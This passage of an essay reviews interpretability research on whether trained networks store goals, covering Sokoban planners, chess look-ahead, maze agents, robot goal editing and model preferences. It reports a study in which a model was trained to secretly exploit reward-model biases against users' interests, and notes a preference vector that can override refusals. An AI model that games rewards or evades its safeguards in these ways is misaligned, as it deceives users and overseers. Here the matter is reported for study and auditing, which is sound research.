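Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how another DRC network builds its plans. They didn't need probes, because individual channels held future moves. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will move right. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which hold the future moves of boxes, of the agent, or of both. The other 37 include channels for the next action, channels for the positions of targets and other objects, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

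They tested this classification by erasing what each group of channels remembered from the previous step, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the path channels' memory reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other channels. There are more path channels, but that doesn't explain the difference, since erasing the memory of a random 37 of them, the same number as the other channels, still reduced the share by 41.3 percent.

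The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They recorded how often this worked in 10,000 moves:

| What they edited | Success (percent) |
|---|---|
| Final next-action channels | 99.7 |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 |
| Agent path channels | 53.2 |
| Box plan, using a probe | 82.5 |
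| Agent plan, using a probe | 20.7 |

The score of 99.7 is the least informative because those channels feed almost directly into the output. Editing them is like rewiring a thermostat's connection to its heater. The path channels' scores are more informative because these channels hold moves that may be many steps away. The agent path channels probably scored lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing one.

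A plan starts as short pieces of path. Given the picture of the board, some of the network's weights activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Other weights then extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the pieces meet. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it.

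Walls produce negative activations. If a path runs into one, the negative activation spreads back along the path and erases its last few squares, so a different path can grow from an earlier turning. The researchers tested this in a level where the path reached a dead end. When they made the activations at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall instead of backing up.

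The network also selects between competing paths. If a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down, both paths appear at first. But at the box's square, the channels for "down" and "right" suppress each other, so a path with a slight advantage soon eliminates the other. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both paths remained. Separate long-term channels store later moves, so a plan to push one box to the right across a square does not erase a plan to push another box down from that square later.

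The researchers used their knowledge of this mechanism to improve the network without retraining it. The network had learned on boards ten squares wide, and on much larger boards its paths faded before they met. It could solve a zigzag puzzle up to 15 squares wide. Multiplying by 1.2 the weights that maintain and extend the paths let it solve the same kind of puzzle up to 25 squares wide, which improved its ability to reach its goal without changing the goal.

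Four other networks, trained separately, had the same main parts. But the researchers could not explain what determines when the network leaves one box to work on another, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes its plan.

### Where is the goal in the Sokoban network?

The edits that sent the agent the long way round changed its plan but not its goal. An edit counted as a success only if all the boxes still ended up on targets. Similarly, marking a road as closed in a route planner changes the route but not the destination.

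Eight channels mainly represent the positions of targets, though some also represent boxes or the agent. These channels are the most obvious place to look for a destination, and they meet part of the standard for an explicit goal because they are identifiable and other parts of the network use them. In an informal note, Taufeeque and colleagues report that ablating one of them changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels. But that channel also carries information about boxes and the agent's future positions, so the change may not have come from losing the target information.

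The ablation that reduced the network's performance by just 10.5 percent erased only the information stored in the channels. The targets are visible on the board at every step, so the network could immediately recover their positions. The small drop therefore does not show that targets are unimportant either.

Neither Sokoban study reports moving the network's representation of a target to an empty square to see whether the agent pushes a box there. This experiment might be hard to do. The weights that start paths at targets get their input directly from the picture of the board, while the known function of the target channels is to help stop paths from running past their ends. If researchers moved a target only in those channels, paths might keep growing from its real position. They would probably have to edit the signal from the picture too, which would be hard to distinguish from making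 the network misread the board.

Even a successful edit of this kind would change only which squares count as targets. The network pushes boxes towards targets, rather than towards corners or away from targets, because its weights start paths at boxes and targets and connect them. In this respect it resembles the thermostat with the card. The destinations are in the activations, but the rule that boxes should go to them seems to be built into the weights, as the 20 degrees is built into Controller B.

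Bush and colleagues' network applied this rule in some very unfamiliar situations. On boards with no agent, where nothing could push a box, it still formed routes from boxes to targets, though it later lost them on some of these boards. It formed a new route when a wall appeared across the planned one, but sometimes kept the old plan when a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route. Judged by the five marks of an explicit goal, the destinations combine fairly well with new information, but nobody has shown that they can be rewritten.

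### Why shorter routes win

The activations in the path channels also behave somewhat like estimates of how good each move is. Targets produce positive activations and obstacles produce negative ones. When paths conflict, the stronger one usually wins. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to the stored value estimates that some reinforcement learning systems use to choose actions.

But training also deducted 0.1 points for every step. A route six steps longer earned 0.6 points less, so a true estimate of future reward would be lower for that route. The researchers found no sign of this penalty in the path channels. The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first.

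They tested this in a level with a 7-square route and a 13-square route, filling in both for the network until each was two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its last stretch reached the target with a stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the network chose the shorter route.

The network prefers short routes, but its path channels don't seem to store a penalty for length, so an engineer could not reverse the preference by changing the penalty's sign. Similarly, water poured into a maze reaches the exit first by the shortest route, although nothing in the water represents length.

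The length of a plan may still affect the network's critic, which estimates the total reward to come. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic counts the active squares in the path channels. As in CoinRun, the critic's estimate does not necessarily control the agent's actions.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work answers "in the affirmative" whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. To be a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it, the network would have to search internally for plans that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

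The case for search is strong. The network generates several possible paths, abandons those that hit obstacles, and selects among the rest. It mostly does this by strengthening and weakening parts of paths rather than scoring each complete plan, but that seems a reasonable way to search. It also has part of a world model, because the weights that extend paths encode where each move leads.

The case for an explicitly represented objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues point to the values in the path channels, but these channels also hold the plan. A path is strong because it started at a box or target, grew straight and met no wall. No separate part represents what makes a plan good, and the preference for short plans comes from the timing. The values also aren't quite an objective, because a value such as "this push is worth 8 points" is a conclusion about how to reach a goal and would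 have to change if the goal did.

The network therefore seems to search for routes to explicitly represented places, using a mostly implicit standard for good routes. If that counts as having an explicit objective, the network is a mesa-optimizer. Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search requires more, namely an objective that someone could replace while leaving the search intact. If the definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires this, the evidence does not establish that the network is one.

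The network still shows that model-free training can produce a planner, and that a planner's preferences can be spread across its activations, its weights and the speed at which it works. A search of the network's path channels would not find a function that scores plans by the rewards used in training, although it solves 99 percent of ordinary levels.

### Chess, where a network can find the right move and not play it

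Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. The network can also play well without the search, and researchers have studied whether it looks ahead when it plays this way.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used puzzles with one best line of play. The researchers changed a detail of the position, such as adding a piece, and copied activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for most squares had little effect. Copying them for the square where the player's second move would land had a large effect, comparable to reducing the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. The network therefore uses information about a later move to choose the current one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior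 of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move in a line, counting both players' moves, and evidence that the network considers more than one line.

But the look-ahead doesn't always determine what the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to each of its 15 layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move and the final output did not. In nearly half of these, the right move led to a forced checkmate.

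The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. When the researchers repeated the earlier tests, they found that it represented the later moves of the winning line and that these representations affected its output. But the final layers overrode the solution. Most of the overridden solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from its bias towards safe play, it found the right move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

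The network plays far better with the late layers than without them, so they aren't simply a flaw. But they make it risky to infer a network's behaviour from a search found inside it. The network also has a separate output that estimates its chance of winning. In 97 percent of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose.

These experiments concern search and the world model it needs. They do not test for a stored goal, and Leela may not have one. The cheese and the Sokoban targets move from level to level, so a network has to detect their positions each time. But the aim of chess is the same in every game, so training could have built it into the weights without producing any activation that represents winning.

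## What has been found inside language models?

Unlike a chess network, whose aim never changes, a language model gets new aims from its users. The same model may have to plan a holiday in the morning and correct a computer program in the afternoon. Its weights stay the same, so something in its activations has to differ with the instruction, as with the thermostat that receives its target once a day. Finding information about a prompted goal inside a language model would therefore not be surprising, but researchers can also show what form that information takes and how the model uses it.

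Training may also give a model aims that no prompt mentions, such as being helpful or pleasing whoever grades its answers. These aims could be the same in every conversation, so training could have built them into the weights alone. Finding that a model stores a goal from its prompt is therefore only weak evidence that it stores one from its training.

For either kind of goal, the weakest evidence is decoding, which means reading the goal with a probe. An edit that changes what the model does shows causal use, and an edit that makes the model competently pursue a different goal is called retargeting.

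### A walk through a text maze

Arghal and colleagues, whose agent picked up useless keys, studied a goal given in a prompt. Their agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights that is small by current standards. At each step, the agent received the whole maze as rows of symbols, with # for a wall, A for the agent and G for the goal. The prompt told it to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing and then moved one square.

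In mazes 7 squares wide, 97 percent of the agent's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79 percent in mazes 15 squares wide. More walls also led to more mistakes. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so it doesn't seem to have relied on a habit such as heading for the top-right corner.

When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. It took the useless key in 17 percent of runs in the mazes without a door, and in 67.3 percent of runs in another set, where two equally short routes led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. But taking the key in that set added no steps, and an agent that chose its route at random would have picked it up half the time. The agent reached the goal in 71.4 percent of these runs and in 75.5 percent of runs without the key. With about 100 runs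 of each, that difference could be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt for these mazes also explained how keys and doors work, and stressed that the agent had to pick up a key before opening a door. The attraction to keys may have come from those instructions.

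An agent that does worse in harder mazes may lack the skill or may not be using it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring goal-directedness by how fully a model uses the abilities it has. If a model measures blocks accurately when that is its whole task, but carelessly when it needs their heights to build a tower, lack of ability can't explain the poor tower. Most models in the study were not fully goal-directed in this sense. The measure uses only behaviour, so a compiled policy could get a perfect score.

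### A blurred map

Arghal and colleagues recorded the agent's activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, before it began to reason. Tokens are the words, parts of words and symbols that a language model reads and writes one at a time. The researchers trained a probe to identify what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. Repeating this for every square produced a map of the maze.

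In mazes 11 squares wide, a non-linear probe identified up to 75.7 percent of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified 39.1 percent. The difference calls for some caution, because a non-linear probe can compute part of the answer itself.

The non-linear probe correctly labelled between 83 and 99 percent of goal squares, depending on the size of the maze. But it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, and a probe that labelled every square as the goal would score 100 percent on this measure. The researchers had repeated the rarer kinds of square in the training data until all kinds were equally common, which probably made these errors more frequent. Still, the probe's top prediction was on average less than two steps from the real goal, so the activations contain the goal's approximate position.

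The researchers then calculated the best moves on this blurred, decoded map to test whether the agent's mistakes made sense there. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor map, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

This is reasonable, but the figure probably overstates the evidence. In an open maze, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a mistake can easily match the decoded map by luck. The share of mistakes that matched was 88.4 percent in mazes with few walls, but only 37.4 percent in mazes without loops, where usually just one move is right. In most conditions, the real maze also predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did, so if the agent was following an internal map, the probe recovered it imperfectly.

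The probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from about 75 percent before the model reasoned to about 60 percent afterwards, and it recognised fewer goal squares. Another probe, which predicted the agent's coming moves, got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, however, the activations from before reasoning were more informative. Once the model has chosen its next move, it may have little need for the goal's position, and it can read the maze again before the following move.

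### A goal, or a square called G?

To test whether the agent used this information, Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. They chose pairs of mazes that called for different moves. None of the 456 edits to a single layer changed the agent's move, but editing all the layers at once always changed it. In a control where both mazes called for the same move, none of the 144 edits changed the move.

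The successful edits replaced activations at the tokens that make up the maze or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer's activations for the whole maze is nearly the same as showing the model a different maze, while replacing them just before the move is more like rewiring a thermostat's output. These edits show that the activations as a whole control the move, as they must, but not that a particular part carries the goal. A probe can decode the map from the activations, but these edits don't show that the model uses it.

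It is also unclear whether the probe found a goal at all. It was trained to decode the location of the square labelled G in the prompt, and a model asked to copy out the maze or count its walls might record that location too. The decoded map shows that the model has descriptive information about G, but a goal representation also needs directive content. A better test would keep G in place and tell the agent to go to another square, or to stay as far from G as possible. If the probe still pointed to G, it would be detecting a feature of the maze, whereas if it pointed to the new destination, it would be detecting something much closer to a goal.

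Some of the same researchers looked further into why the agent's moves don't match its knowledge. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) again used GPT-OSS-20B, in one fixed maze with a key and a door. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway, rather like the rats that disliked the pellets but kept pressing the lever.

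Okcu and colleagues tried to change the agent's move by editing activations from the end of its reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, as often as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations in one layer for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8 percent of cases at best.

Editing the written reasoning worked far better. When the researchers paired one position with reasoning the model had written for another, the model gave the move that suited the reasoning an average probability of at least 60 percent. It gave the move it had originally made from the position shown at most 17 percent. Even adding a single sentence that said the second-favourite move was correct usually changed the model's choice.

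So part of this agent's working state is in its own notes, which are easy to find and rewrite. But the experiments changed the notes' conclusions about the next move, not the destination. Editing the notes to say that the goal was on a different square would better test whether the goal is stored there.

Okcu and colleagues also inferred from the agent's moves how much it valued each state of the maze. On states not used for fitting, these values predicted 45.2 percent of moves after reasoning and 29.2 percent before reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These predictions are too weak to establish what the agent's goal was.

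### Giving a robot a different task

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) come closer to retargeting in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*. They studied OpenVLA, which is built on the language model Llama 2 and produces a robot's movements from a camera image and a written instruction. They tested it in a simulated scene where the robot can do ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove, and only the instruction determines which one it should do.

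The robot completed 78 percent of ordinary tasks, but when an instruction told it *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 79 percent of runs. In the other runs it did nothing that counted as a task. A probe could easily detect the word "not" in the early layers, but the word had no detectable effect on which task the robot carried out. None of the instructions in the robot's last round of training had contained a "not".

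Srivastava and Aqlan then traced where the instruction has its effect. In layer 8 of 32, the activations at the words of the instruction almost completely determine the first part of the robot's movement. From layer 16 onwards, most of the influence has moved to the last token of the prompt. They tried to make the robot do a different task by editing activations in various places:

| What they edited | Layer | Runs in which the robot did the other task |
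|---|---|---|
| Words of the instruction, with a fixed vector | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Later layers, with fixed vectors or with one replacement before each movement | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Every token of the movement, with replaced activations | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Every token of the movement, with replaced activations | 24 | 15 of 18 |

The robot's movement consists of several tokens, and the model can read the instruction again as it generates each one. If researchers edit the model's internal state only at the last token of the prompt, the first part of the movement follows the new task and the rest follows the old one.

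The edit at layer 8 is retargeting, at least on a small scale. The researchers computed the vector from other runs and added it to the activations, and the robot then usually completed a different task. However, layer 8 is early, and the edit was applied to the words of the instruction, so it may not be very different from rewriting the instruction.

The edit may also have selected one of ten learned routines, since the robot had trained on every task in this experiment. When Srivastava and Aqlan gave it new combinations of familiar objects and places, it did a similar training task instead in 5 of 24 runs. For example, it put the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese. An explicit goal can select a compiled policy, but a robot that works this way can pursue only the goals for which it has learned a routine.

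### The last word of a rhyme

Language models can also set themselves small targets that nobody has given them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They looked at the model's features, which are patterns of activations that each correspond to a particular concept. Features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic recounts that the researchers had guessed the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

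When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although this didn't rhyme. The edits worked only at the line break.

This is evidence of causal use and of retargeting, though the target is a single word a few words ahead. In one respect it is better evidence than the edits to the maze-solving mouse. Those edits might only have made the network misread its surroundings, whereas the word "green" was nowhere in the poem to be misread, and the model chose the words before it to lead up to it. The edit changed the planned ending but not the aim of writing a rhyming poem, which came from the prompt.

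*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model counts as planning only if a representation helps cause both a later word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For instance, a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a" beforehand. Even large models seldom plan far ahead when writing rhymes.

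Other models often contain information about a coming rhyme without depending on it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. Probes at the end of the first line could read the future rhyme in all three families, more easily in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information to choose the word. *What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme across many models. These findings are compatible, because a model may respond to a strong signal that researchers add even if it normally chooses the rhyme later.

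### A goal installed by training

When a model acquires a goal through training, researchers usually don't know what goal to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by giving a model a hidden objective themselves. They trained it on documents describing supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those biases, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, even where this made its answers worse for users.

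The model went on to exploit other biases that it had only read about, which a separate habit for each rewarded bias would not explain. It behaved as though it combined a general aim, to do whatever earns high scores from reward models, with new information about what earns them. That is one mark of an explicit goal, although the evidence here comes from behaviour.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, trying unusual prompts and inspecting the model's features. The fourth team, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. Some of the relevant features responded to text about reward models and their biases. This is decoding, and it may reveal the model's knowledge of the biases rather than its aim of exploiting them. The teams' task was to discover the objective, so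 the audit didn't test whether anyone could replace it with another.

### Utilities from forced choices

For ordinary models, researchers have tried to infer trained preferences from choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They then looked for a utility function that fitted each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then

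P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Linear probes also predicted the utilities from a model's activations, more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that emerge as they grow.

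The choices are more orderly than one might expect, but the model need not store a utility function that fits them. A model that had learned from human writing which outcomes people generally prefer would also choose consistently, and a probe could read from its activations how good an outcome sounds. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models' training texts overlap.

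They also changed a small Llama model's utilities by training it further to answer as a simulated assembly of citizens would, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. This is like replacing a thermostat with one that has a different setting. It doesn't show that the old setting was in a part someone could have edited, so the evidence for internal utilities comes only from decoding.

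The choices may depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared countries again, using one answer scale with a neutral option and one without. GPT-4o favoured some countries when it had to take a side, but chose the neutral option for every pair of countries when it was available.

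The forced preferences could still be meaningful, since a person with a slight bias might also say "no preference" when allowed to. Mazeika and colleagues had also noted that the model's answers may contradict such preferences when it is asked about them directly. But a preference that disappears when a neutral answer is available is poor evidence of a goal that guides the model's behaviour in general.

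Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could closely reproduce six models' numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. The models were estimating what a person would want, such as how much they would pay. The result casts doubt on whether the models use a single internal scale for such estimates, but it doesn't directly concern the models' own preferences.

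### A vector for liking

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) let two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted utilities to the choices. A linear probe on each model's activations then predicted the utilities of new tasks, with a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It predicted them more accurately than a similar probe on a separate program that only encodes the text of the task.

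The probe's weights form a direction in the model's activations, which Gilg and colleagues call a preference vector. They added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. In Gemma, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1 percent under strong negative steering to 99 percent under strong positive steering. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The same methods produced no comparable change in Qwen. The study therefore shows that the vector causally influences Gemma's choices, but for Qwen it shows only that preferences can be decoded from the activations.

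The vector apparently carries information about how much the model's current character favours something, rather than a fixed set of values. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe began to score harmful answers above harmless ones. The same vector still controlled the model's choices, and strengthening it during open-ended conversation appeared to make the evil character more evil.

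This makes it a poor candidate for retargeting. An estimate such as "this task is worth doing" depends on the standard the model applies, much as the value of a push in Sokoban depends on where the targets are. Steering changes the estimate for one task but not the standard. To change the standard, researchers would need to find what makes the evil character's estimates differ from the helpful assistant's, and here the difference came from the prompt.

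The vector may not be specific to preferences. It also distinguishes true statements from false ones, and steering with it can override the model's refusal to answer harmful requests. It could be a general signal of approval that the model uses for many purposes, including choosing a task.

### Estimates of success

In reinforcement learning, an estimate of future reward can help a system choose actions, so researchers have looked for such estimates in language models. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using its activations before it began to answer. Probes that used fewer than 1 percent of a layer's activations predicted this about as well as probes that used the whole layer.

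They then set the most informative 1 percent to zero in one layer of a model that had solved 75.2 percent of a set of maths problems. Its score fell to between 1.2 and 37 percent, depending on the layer. Setting a random 1 percent to zero had little effect on the score. Setting the informative ones to zero in one layer also had little effect on questions that only required recalling facts.

The activations clearly matter for solving problems, but it is less certain that this is because they estimate success. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and point out that the activations they selected may overlap with unusually large ones. In one layer, removing activations that a standard method for shrinking networks ranks as important also cut the score, to 48.2 percent.

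An estimate of success is a forecast, not a goal, and the same is true of the critic's estimates in CoinRun. The probe learned to predict correct answers because the researchers used correctness as the reward. A student who dislikes mathematics can still predict quite accurately which exam questions they will get right.
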